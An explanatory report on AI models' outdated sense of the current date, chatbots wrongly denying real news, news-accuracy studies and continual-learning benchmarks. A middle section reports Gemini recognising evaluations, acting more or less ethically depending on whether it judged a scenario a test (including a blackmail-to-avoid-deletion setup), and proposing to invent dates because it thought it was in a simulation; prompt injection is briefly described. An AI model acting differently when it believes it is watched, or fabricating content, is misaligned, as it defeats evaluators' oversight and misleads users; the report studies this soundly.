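The prompt read "The current year is", followed by the target year. Across 351 targets from 1900 to 2250, this prompt set the declarative year correctly in 94.6% of cases and the associative year in 1.7% (six targets). The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six successes were for targets close to the model's existing present. The 94.6% depended on earlier fine-tuning with a dated system prompt. Without that fine-tuning, the same model gave the right declarative year in 50.7% of cases.

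Fine-tuning on shifted years changed the declarative year as intended for all eight targets the team tried, but the associative year matched the target only for 2029 and was one year off for 2041. These two cases matter more than the overall failure suggests, since a developer would normally want to move a model's present forward by a year or two and has no use for 2223. But even for these two targets, the models did not separate past from future cleanly. They scored 0.81 and 1.24, where 0 is a perfect match between years and tenses, while the models edited for verb tense scored 0.09 and 0.02 for the same targets.

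Editing changes selected weights directly. An edit aimed at the associative year brought that year within six years of the target in all eight cases and left the declarative year at 2022 or 2023. An edit aimed at the declarative year changed only the declarative year.

### What the small models can show about Gemini

Gemini's weights are private, so the Stanford team could not look for either year inside it. The most closely related models they tested were Google's open Gemma 3 models. In the 12-billion-parameter version, a dated prompt set the declarative year correctly for 98.6% of targets and the associative year for 31.1%. In the 27-billion-parameter version, the figures were only 29.6% and 25.6%, while in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 of the same size they were 100% and 53.3%. These results vary too much, with no steady trend by size, to support a numerical prediction for Gemini.

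The excerpts from Gemini resemble the split in the small models. The reasoning repeats the date from the prompt but still treats it as the future. However, the Stanford experiments tested verbs after a bare year, not whether a model with an early associative year is more likely to reject a news article. OLMo2 also answers without the long reasoning in which Gemini's doubts appear. The study makes it plausible that pretraining gives a model an outdated present that a dated prompt does not remove, but this would apply to any model trained in the usual way. The user who published the February excerpts also worked with Claude and GPT models and singled out Gemini for this problem, so something in Gemini's later training probably made the problem worse.

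### Proposed causes

Blair suspects that Google's reinforcement learning used too many test-like tasks, which led the model to treat almost anything as a test. During a casual coding task, it gave her estimates of between 10% and 65% for the chance that it was being evaluated. This habit might raise benchmark scores, in which case Google would have had little reason to notice it. Blair also got the model to reproduce the BIG-bench benchmark's "canary string", a marker included in the benchmark's files to help developers exclude them from training. This is weaker evidence of training on the benchmark than it seems, because the marker also appears on pages that only discuss benchmarks, and the review that quotes Karpathy reports that Google filters its data by the contents of tests and does not search for the marker.

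Another proposed cause is training the model to resist manipulation. Attackers hide instructions in documents and web pages, a technique called prompt injection, and often include false claims about the model's situation. A model trained to reject such claims might also reject a user's claim about an unexpected date. This would fit Gemini's rejection of Karpathy's articles and its doubts about search results in February. It is still a guess, and only Google could test it, by training versions of Gemini with and without this defence.

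Resisting false statements is otherwise desirable, and OpenAI listed gullibility among GPT-4's main limitations. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may go back to its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for instance by claiming that crabs have never existed. The guide suggests telling the model to treat the supplied text as the only source of truth. That instruction should help with genuine news, but it would also make the model accept forged news. A better rule would take the date of each claim into account, because documents from 2024 are excellent evidence that crabs exist but cannot show who held an office in late 2025.

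### Stating the date, and training for the gap

The simplest remedy is to put the date in the prompt. Google recommends telling the smaller Gemini 3 Flash to follow the supplied date, reminding it that the year is 2025 and stating its January 2025 cutoff. With both dates, the model can work out how much time has passed since the cutoff. But a reminder with a fixed year becomes false on 1 January, so the software should fill in the date automatically.

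Stating a date affects a model's claims of knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this in the opposite direction by asking models to answer as of a past date. They gave GPT-5 multiple-choice questions about American inflation, share prices and interest rates. Each value appeared in two options, one for already knowing the outcome and one for predicting it. An instruction to answer as of a date just before the outcome cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed. The outcomes were still in its weights and still affected its choices. An investor who tested a trading strategy this way could mistake remembered outcomes for successful predictions.

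The date also affects answers that have nothing to do with time. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) gave six open models questions on general knowledge, maths, programming and following instructions, and changed only the date in the system prompt. Switching between two dates from 2024 to 2026 turned a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse. These changes mostly cancelled out, and overall accuracy shifted by a median of 2.3 percentage points. Moving the date by one day affected 4.3% of answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once. Most of the effect therefore looks like general sensitivity to small changes and has little to do with time. This is no reason to leave out the date, but researchers comparing models should fix and record it. None of the eleven evaluation programs and leaderboards that Zahran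 and colleagues examined fixes the date by default.

A reader of the February excerpts suggested teaching models during training that their knowledge will be months old when people use them. They would then expect search results to contain unfamiliar news, as someone would after months in a cave. Supervised fine-tuning would be a natural stage to teach this, since OLMo2 acquired its declarative year there. The examples could show the model accepting real articles from after the pretraining cutoff. They would also need some forged articles, or the model might learn to believe anything with a recent date.

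### When ordinary use looks like a test

Evaluators place models in invented situations to predict how they will behave in real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that these predictions may fail if a model recognises a test and acts on that recognition. Evaluators therefore search the model's reasoning for remarks about being in a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of such awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 much more often in handcrafted tests than in real or simulated everyday use, so a remark of this kind was some evidence of a handcrafted test. Gemini's reasoning contains similar remarks about a newsletter or a question on current affairs. When they appear in an evaluation, the cause may be an unrealistic scenario or just a date later than the model's training data.

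A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied Gemini in three sets of invented situations. In one, the model learns from company emails that the employee about to delete it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. The researchers used a language model to judge whether Gemini acted ethically and whether its reasoning treated the situation as artificial. Gemini acted unethically less often than its overall average when its reasoning described a trap or a safety test, and more often when it described a puzzle or a simulation. The team notes that this association may not be causal. A test could still make Gemini look either better or worse than it would in real use, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) warns of errors in both directions for simulated cyberattacks.

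In one of Google DeepMind's examples, Gemini's reasoning proposed inventing plausible dates because the situation was only a simulation. A model that mistakes a real request from 2026 for a simulation might invent references for the same reason. This could explain the dead links in the Antigravity case, although one user's report is not enough to establish this.

An evaluator can remove the clue by setting a scenario before the model's cutoff, but real users always write after the cutoff. Running each scenario twice, once with a date before the cutoff and once with a date after, would show how much of the model's behaviour depends on the date.

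## The chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro

On Saturday 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas, captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, the magazine Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers, why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Wired used the free, default versions of the first three because most people use those. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces the replies from ChatGPT and Perplexity.

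ChatGPT's reply began "That didn't happen" and stated that there had been no invasion or arrest and that Maduro was still in power. It attributed the user's supposed confusion to sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions or criminal charges for military action. Perplexity replied that the premise of the question was "not supported by credible reporting or official records". It added that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

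In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake. The raid was only hours old that morning, so a correct answer had to come from a search.

Wired's question assumed that the capture had happened, and two services wrongly rejected this premise. Models also make the opposite mistake of accepting a false premise, for instance when a cancer patient's question rests on a false belief. True and false premises can look alike. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes asking several chatbots why Ukraine bombed the monastery. To a model trained before both events, this question looks much like Wired's, since both ask why a surprising attack happened and the training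 data mention neither attack. Without a current source, the model cannot determine that "That didn't happen" is a reasonable reply to NPR's question but a serious error in reply to Wired's.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect

Wired called the denials "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff in September 2024. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism disagreed and blamed inconsistent decisions about when to search the web. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), it reported that ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly when asked the same question on 5 January. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone could not explain why the answer had changed.

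Searching takes computing power and makes the user wait, so most services do not search for every message. An automated router uses the prompt's wording and context to determine whether the model needs a search or another tool. The router can wrongly classify a prompt as answerable from the training data alone. Companies do not publish how their routers work, and OpenAI says in its marketing only that "ChatGPT will choose to search the Web based on what you ask".

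Perplexity gave a more specific explanation. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that something in the phrasing or context had led the system to spend fewer resources on the question, and that the answer may then have relied on stale data. If so, the system saved effort on the kind of question that most needs checking, since a true report of an extraordinary event can look a lot like an invented one.

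The Tow Center's test has a weakness, because two days passed between the wrong answer and the right one. Marcus tried the question a couple of hours after Wired and found that OpenAI had "apparently already patched this particular problem". A Slashdot commenter also got up-to-date answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot that afternoon. OpenAI may have changed something by hand, or the growing coverage may have made the router more likely to search. Neither would involve new weights, so the Tow Center is probably right that the cutoff was not the deciding factor. To show that ChatGPT's decisions were inconsistent even without such changes, someone would have had to ask the same question many times that morning.

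Wired and the Tow Center were partly explaining different things. The cutoff explains why the capture was missing from the weights, and a missing or inadequate search explains why it was also missing from the context window. A model that lacks the information in both places could still reply that it has no information about recent events, and another Slashdot commenter remarked that nobody would have complained about that. The Tow Center worried that confident denials could persuade users that someone had manipulated them. It also objected to Wired's advice to remember that chatbots are likely to be out of date, since users cannot see or control the router. The Tow Center argued that a product is defective if it is advertised as having real-time search but fails to search when asked a plain question about the news.

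### From a question to a searched answer

Deciding to search is only the start, and a service can go wrong at each later step as well.

Deciding whether to search is especially difficult when news comes up in passing. Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a personal blog post, describes a conversation about American foreign policy in which the user mentioned Maduro's capture. The chatbot argued at length that he was still president and in Caracas. The user had not asked for news, which may be why the chatbot did not search for it.

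When the service runs a search, the model writes the query, and outdated information in its weights can affect the wording. Suppose someone asks whether the mayor of Port Ellery has commented on a flood. A model that still associates the office with Ana Ruiz may search for "Ana Ruiz flood statement", find her remarks on an earlier flood and miss the name of her successor, Tom Okafor.

The system then has to select pages from the results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several models whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly replied that there were no such reports, but falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, citing fake news articles. Propaganda can enter answers the same way. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026)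 reported that the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders had found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets.

The model must also read the selected pages accurately. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, includes an answer from Gemini about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Gemini took its main evidence from a satirical radio segment and misquoted it. The link beside the claim led to a video from a different news organisation that contained none of the information in the answer.

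Finally, the model has to reconcile the pages with the information in its weights. Gemini 3's reasoning sometimes dismissed genuine search results as simulated, and a model can also mix old and new facts in one answer. Full Fact asked xAI's Grok whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly said he had not, but attributed a false quotation to Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article on the claim, Grok corrected the quotation but then said Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Mamdani took office in January 2026, more than a year after the reported cutoff of Grok-4, the model Full Fact believed it was using. Grok probably drew the correction from the new article while still relying on its older weights for who was mayor.

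Small failure rates at each step add up, so a service can search competently and still make frequent mistakes. If, for illustration, each of the five steps went right 97% of the time, independently of the others, about 14% of answers (1 − 0.97⁵) would go wrong somewhere.

### How often assistants get the news wrong

Researchers knew by 2023 that search results could make models much more accurate. *FreshLLMs* (Vu et al., 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, some have answers that change over several years or within one year, and the rest contain false premises. Models without search did poorly on recent facts and false premises. Adding Google search results to the prompt, ordered by date with the newest last, more than doubled GPT-4's accuracy under strict grading, which required every claim in an answer to be true and current. But the researchers'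 program ran a search for every question, so the experiment did not test whether a model would choose to search on its own.

Later studies tested finished products, including whether and how they searched. In the largest, the EBU and BBC study, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, in late May and early June 2025. Journalists judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and any views the assistant had added to the cited reporting. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, and 20% had significant accuracy problems.

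The 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing or unsuitable source, though news reports often presented it as the share of answers that misrepresented the news. The 20% is a better measure of false or outdated content. The questions began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's reporting where possible. Most users would not ask for this, and it gave the assistants more chances to fail on sourcing.

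Excluding sourcing problems, answers about changing events had the most issues. Journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those on the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, compared with 9% on the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. Some of the errors were out-of-date answers. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reported that ChatGPT had named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. DW, the German broadcaster, reported an answer that still had Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO, months after Mark Rutte had replaced him. The assistants seldom admitted that they did not know, declining to answer only 0.5% of all questions.

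Full Fact's August 2026 analysis focused on claims already spreading online. From February, its reporters asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about a claim just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Many were misidentified images and videos, such as an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window that most of the models called real. These errors have less to do with knowledge cutoffs than with the difficulty of tracing a picture. Full Fact did not report how many answers were correct, so its error count can't be converted into an error rate.

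In the second round of questions, every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window gave the right answer once the fact check was online. Models continued to give false answers in other cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models, still described footage of a real market fire from 2020 as AI-generated.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used ChatGPT through the developer interface, which differs from the consumer product, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images or videos themselves. Google objected that Full Fact had used older models through a similar interface. Google retested the same claims on the Gemini website and reported that the answers there consistently debunked them. These are reasonable objections to treating the results as typical of the public apps. But Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when there may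 have been more reporting for the models to find.

Two studies before the American midterm elections of November 2026 also found many errors. In May, Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, health and other subjects. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. The study's often-quoted 90% failure rate also counts bias and poor choice of sources.

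In the other study, the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, asked seven chatbots and AI search tools practical questions such as how and when to vote. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report, 13.9% of the answers collected in October were outdated or inaccurate. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

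### Whether newer models search more reliably

Overall accuracy has probably improved. The BBC's own journalists found significant issues in 51% of answers in their first study, published in February 2025, and in 37% in the second. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat false claims from the news. On average, they did so about 35% of the time in August 2025 (Euronews, 2025) and a little over 28% of the time in January 2026 (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). The claims change between rounds, so part of the difference may come from easier questions. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that in a later NPR test, chatbots debunked most of the propaganda falsehoods and did better than search engines.

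The progress has been uneven, and an assistant that does well on one test may do badly on another.

| Assistant | Significant issues in news answers, May–June 2025 | Repeated false claims, August 2025 | Wrong or outdated voting information, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 40% | 1 in 10 |
| Claude | Not tested | 10% | 1 in 3 |
| Copilot | 37% | About 35% | 1 in 4 |
| Gemini | 76% | 17% | Rate not reported |
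| Perplexity | 30% | 46% | Rate not reported |

Claude repeated false claims least often in NewsGuard's test but gave wrong voting information more often than ChatGPT or Copilot in the other. The two tests were run more than a year apart on different versions, and they also require different skills. A model can sometimes reject a false claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, but a registration deadline can change from one election to the next, so the model has to find the current page. Searching more does not by itself make answers more accurate. Perplexity is built around search, and its rate in NewsGuard's test rose from zero in 2024 to 46% a year later.

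These tests score finished answers without recording whether the service searched, so they cannot show whether routers now make better decisions than ChatGPT's did on the morning of the raid. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* comes closer, because its researchers put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The chatbots answered many of them reliably, but sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Daily repetition can reveal an answer that switches between right and wrong while the facts stay the same. Developers could measure the cause directly, since their logs record which of those answers involved a search.

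## Teaching trained models new facts: two test suites from 2026

A search result helps a model for one conversation. To give the model the same fact permanently, a developer has to change its weights. Continual learning means gaining new knowledge or skill after the original training without losing the old. Two test suites from 2026 measured how well current methods work. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July by a team based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, compared eight methods under the same rules. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, from that year's ICML machine learning conference, introduced ImprintBench, which measures what a system can do with new information besides repeating it. Neither found a method that works for every kind of change.

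### A change of prime minister

Suppose Marek Sorel replaces Ilse Brandt as prime minister of an imaginary country, Norvania, after an election. A person who hears this also concludes that Sorel now appoints the cabinet and will represent Norvania at the next summit, and that Brandt is a former prime minister. The person's other beliefs should stay the same, including who held the office last year, where Brandt was born, and who leads the neighbouring countries.

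A developer now trains a finished model on the sentence "The prime minister of Norvania is Marek Sorel". Training adjusts the weights to make Sorel's name more probable after those words. The loss for that sentence doesn't measure how the model answers "Who appoints the cabinet?", so the model may still answer "Brandt" to that question. Making the name more probable after the office also doesn't necessarily make the office more probable after the name, so the model may have no answer to "Who is Marek Sorel?" A single training sentence lacks the varied wordings and stated consequences that an important fact has in a pretraining corpus. In the Stanford experiments on the current year, editing the year that a small model stated similarly did not change the verbs it used.

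### Why training on new facts damages old ones

Much of a language model consists of feed-forward layers, each of which processes every token with the same two large grids of weights:

output = W₂ · σ(W₁ · x)

Here x is the list of numbers that represents the current token, W₁ and W₂ are the grids, and σ is a fixed function. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) point out that every weight in both grids contributes to every token, so any update can alter the model's behaviour on all future text. An update that makes Sorel more probable also slightly shifts the calculation behind an answer about chemistry. During pretraining, the model soon trains on a chemistry document, which corrects the shift. If the new material is all about politics, nothing corrects it, and the shifts accumulate.

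The result is catastrophic forgetting, which researchers described in small neural networks as early as 1989. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), by Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues at Meta, measured it in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, fell by 89%. With LoRA, a popular technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, the score still fell by 71%, because the added weights also affect every token.

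The traditional remedy is replay, which means mixing old training documents with the new ones. Replay works, but Lin and colleagues note that the amount of material to replay grows as the model learns more. A modern model has also gone through several stages of training, so the developer must preserve its tendency to follow instructions as well as its facts. The developer does not have to mix in all the older text, as a reader objected when Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* stated that updating a model means retraining it on everything it already learned plus the new material.

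Continued training of this kind can bring modest gains. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) tested six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions from web pages newer than any of the training text. All but the model that had trained on the most data improved, and the average score rose by 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gain was about as large as on questions from the period the training text covered, even though that text could not have contained the answers to the newer questions. This suggests that the benefit came more from general familiarity with recent topics than from learning particular facts.

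### Eight methods on one small model

The Berkeley-led team defines continual learning as becoming more competent as the world changes. It distinguishes change across domains, where the model is given a new kind of task, from change over time, where the task stays the same while its circumstances change. Change over time includes changes in individual facts, slow trends in noisy data, and changes that the model's own actions make to its surroundings.

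Each test has several stages in a fixed order. At every stage the method updates the model or its instructions, and the researchers then test it on all the stages, including those still to come. They write R(i, j) for the accuracy on stage j after update i. With K stages, backward transfer measures how much the later stages damaged the earlier ones:

BWT = (1/(K − 1)) Σ [R(K, k) − R(k, k)]

The sum includes every stage k except the last. If a model scores 60% on tool use right after practising it and 45% at the end, that stage contributes −15 points. Forward transfer compares the model's score on a stage it has not yet reached with its score on that stage before any updates.

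Most of the tests used Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off. Some of the methods use distillation, which trains a model to imitate the output of a "teacher" model. In this study, the teacher is an earlier version of the same model.

| Method | Family | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Prompting | Rewrites the system prompt, tests the versions and keeps the best |
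| ACE | Prompting | Maintains a written playbook of advice and edits it entry by entry |
| SFT | Fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on correct answers |
| SDFT | Fine-tuning with distillation | Trains all the weights while pulling the model towards its previous version |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | Samples eight answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely |
| SDPO | Reinforcement learning with distillation | Trains the model to prefer its high-scoring answers to its low-scoring ones |
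| Cartridges | Compression | Freezes the weights and condenses documents into a trained block that the model reads before each question |
| In-place TTT | Compression | Adjusts some weights while the model reads an input, then resets them |

### New tasks and changed facts

In the test of change across domains, the model learned to call software tools, then to calculate with figures from financial reports, and then to answer biology questions, with 500 examples of each. SDFT did best and was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks. GEPA raised the finance score by almost 40% during the finance stage but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage.

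GEPA's loss is less serious than it looks. The three tasks require different answer formats, and an answer in the wrong format scores zero, so a prompt rewritten for biology could cause otherwise correct finance answers to score zero. GEPA also does not change the model's weights. An operator who had saved the finance prompt could restore the skill by reloading it, whereas undoing a full fine-tuning run requires a saved copy of all the weights.

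The test of changed facts resembles the Norvanian election example. The team compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February, and extracted facts that had changed from one copy to the next. Each of the three stages had 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. The team used another 50 facts, which had not changed and were not in the training questions, to check whether a method had damaged other knowledge.

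Answers were short, and the team scored them by word overlap with the correct answer. P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). If the correct answer is "Marek Sorel", the answer "Prime Minister Marek Sorel" has P = 0.5 and R = 1, so its F1 is 0.67. An answer counted as correct if its F1 was at least 0.5.

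GEPA did best on changed facts, scoring 0.24 in the final stage, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It had an advantage because it chose its prompts by their scores on the validation questions, which contained changed facts, and could write new facts directly into the prompt. SDFT, the best method for new domains, did badly, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO improved on changed facts by 1.6 points on average, and by 6.2 points in its best stage, without a similar drop on unchanged facts. The team concluded that methods which keep a model close to its earlier version have trouble teaching it changed facts, a failure the team calls "catastrophic memorizing".

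An appendix to the same paper weakens this conclusion, because many of the Wikipedia edits did not reflect new facts. One of the "changed" facts gives Buenos Aires as São Paulo's twin city, although a city can have several twins. Other edits only reordered a list or changed formatting. The researchers therefore built a cleaner version of the test. They kept only kinds of facts with a single checkable answer, used a language model to discard cosmetic edits, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers.

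In the cleaner test, SDFT no longer harmed the unchanged facts, so noisy data probably caused most of the damage in the first version. But neither SDFT nor SFT learned the changed facts. SDPO and GRPO learned some of them but still got most wrong. Both reached about 0.22 in the last stage, where SDPO started at 0.17.

The small amount of training is one possible reason. Every weight-changing method went through its 500 examples only once, in about 16 updates, whereas an important fact appears many times in pretraining data. More training might have taught the model more, but with a greater risk of forgetting.

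Reinforcement learning also preserved old knowledge relatively well in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). Supervised fine-tuning on a series of tasks reduced a model's score on MMMU, a broad test of general knowledge, from 52.1% to 40.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 54.2%. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so its weights need to change less. Training on its own answers also limits what the model can learn. If none of its eight attempts names Sorel, the training has no correct answer to reward, so a surprising new fact may need another method.

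### Weak trends and the model's own actions

For the slow trend, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall in the following 30 days. Accuracy started at about 50%. On future years, SDFT rose to about 62%, and Cartridges stayed between 55% and 58%. Both prompting methods got worse, and so did GRPO, which had been the best weight-changing method on changed facts. Share prices move for many reasons not in the report, so a reward based on them often reinforces bad reasoning that happened to give the right answer.

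SDFT's success here is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test has only 50 filings a year. Once the model has trained on 2019, only the 2020 filings are left as future data, so a score of 62% means 31 correct predictions out of 50. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

In the last setting, an agent operated Gmail and other web applications. In one chain of tasks, it had to create a label, rename it, and apply the renamed label to an email, so a mistake in the first step made the later steps fail. A program checked the state of the application after each step, regardless of what the agent reported. An ACE playbook, written from the agent's earlier attempts, raised the success rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate from zero to 40% on three-step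 chains and to 6.7% on ten-step chains. That model was trained on successful runs by larger models, so its improvement is evidence that a small model can copy stronger ones, but little evidence that it can learn from its own experience.

Written advice helped when the agent needed to remember how an application works, but it helped little when the agent had to find a weak pattern across thousands of pages. The team cautions against reading the results as a definitive ranking of methods, since a larger model, or one that reasons before answering, might behave differently.

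### What ImprintBench asks of a new fact

The questions in the Wikipedia test are about the changed fact itself. ImprintBench adds questions about what follows from that fact, in three areas: news events, changes to open-source software, and records of a user's changing preferences. An automatic pipeline generates the questions and can produce new ones as events happen, so that future models cannot have seen them in training. The table shows how the six abilities covered by the benchmark apply to Norvania.

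| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Who won Norvania's election? |
| Temporal update | Who is prime minister now? |
| Referential resolution | What did the winner of June's election do before entering politics? |
| Multi-hop reasoning | What is the birthplace of Norvania's prime minister? |
| Implicit relevance | Write the guest list for a summit of the region's leaders. |
| Boundary awareness | Who will be Sorel's finance minister, if the reports don't name one? |

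The birthplace question requires the model to combine the new fact that Sorel is prime minister with older knowledge about him. The guest list request does not mention an election, so the model has to use the news without being reminded of it. In the last example, the correct response is "I don't know."

ImprintBench found common failures in both retrieval-based and training-based systems, though the reasons could easily differ. Retrieval software searches for text related to the request, so a request for a guest list is unlikely to turn up election results. A model trained on the election results doesn't need to search for them, but it was also trained on years of text about Prime Minister Brandt and may still treat him as the prime minister.

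Two other benchmarks also found that systems handle updates poorly even when they have access to them. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) used real events from 2024 and 2025 to test models whose knowledge ended earlier. Existing methods struggled to keep a coherent account of events as the facts changed. The paper proposes a form of retrieval that links events chronologically, so that the model can identify when one report supersedes another. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) gave 14 models a text in instalments in which individual facts changed several times, and found significant limitations in the models' ability to track the changes. A long context window therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use the latest version of a fact.

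### Stored notes compared with changed weights

The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude rely on saved notes and do not change the model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes these notes as a profile of the user, summarised from past conversations. Coding agents use similar files that describe a project and its conventions, and they reread them every session. Transformer compares this to the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

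Creating notes takes much less computing than creating new weights. A model can write a note in seconds, and because all users share the same weights, a server can handle many users' requests together. A private set of added weights can be small. A LoRA adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer. But if each user's weights differ, the server can no longer process everyone's requests as efficiently. Notes also use computing after they are written, since the model has to reread them in every conversation.

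Weights can hold far more than notes. A profile shares the context window with the user's documents and questions, so the software must choose what to include and shorten it, and it may leave out details that matter later. Knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the window. A small adapter still has limits, and Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can amend a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

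Notes are also easier to undo, since a user can correct or delete a single one. An operator can detach an adapter, but that removes everything in it, including what was correct. To undo a change to the shared weights reliably, the developer has to restore an earlier copy, which erases everything the model learned after it.

A system can remember an exchange without learning from it. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that many benchmarks test only recall, because they give the system a ready-made history and ask questions about it. Tests that measure whether feedback on earlier attempts improves later ones provide better evidence of learning. The survey also warns that a model can store its own mistaken reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts.

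*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests for improvement of this kind in six fields, including database analysis, disease forecasting and strategic games. Each field contains a series of related problems with a hidden structure that a system could learn and use. The benchmark measures a system's gain from experience separately from its initial skill. *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, which summarises the results, reports that models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 learned more when their earlier attempts remained in the context window than when they used dedicated memory systems. The memory systems' summaries may have discarded details that later mattered, but keeping everything in context works only until the window is full.

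### Changing only a few weights

To reduce forgetting, Lin and colleagues store new facts in weights that little else depends on. They replaced one feed-forward layer of their model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots. For each token, the layer runs four parallel lookups, each of which retrieves the 32 best-matching slots, and combines their contents. Any given prediction therefore uses only a small part of the table.

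Simply training every slot that the new text activates still caused forgetting, because some slots help with grammar and other general tasks. The team needed to find those that were specific to the new fact, and borrowed a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words. For each slot it computes

score = (slot's share of lookups in the new text) × log[(B + 1)/(b + 1)]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, here 1,000, and b is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot used in all 1,000 scores zero, because log 1 is zero, however often the new text uses it. For a slot used in only nine, the logarithm is 4.6. Training then changes only the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes everything else.

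With this method, the model learned the 1,000 trivia facts at least as well as with full fine-tuning, and its NaturalQuestions score fell by 11% instead of 89%. The researchers turned each fact into a statement and filled each training batch with paraphrases of it, so the model did not depend on one wording. In a second experiment, the model learned from 1,824 Wikipedia passages. All the methods could reach the same score on questions about the passages, but the model again forgot much less with the sparse method. Part of this advantage came from a change of optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, but the model still forgot less with the sparse method when every method used the same optimiser.

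An 11% loss would be a serious problem for a model that had to keep learning. If each round of 1,000 new facts caused the same proportional loss, the model would keep only 31% of its original score after ten rounds. The experiment stopped after one round, so the loss from later rounds is unknown.

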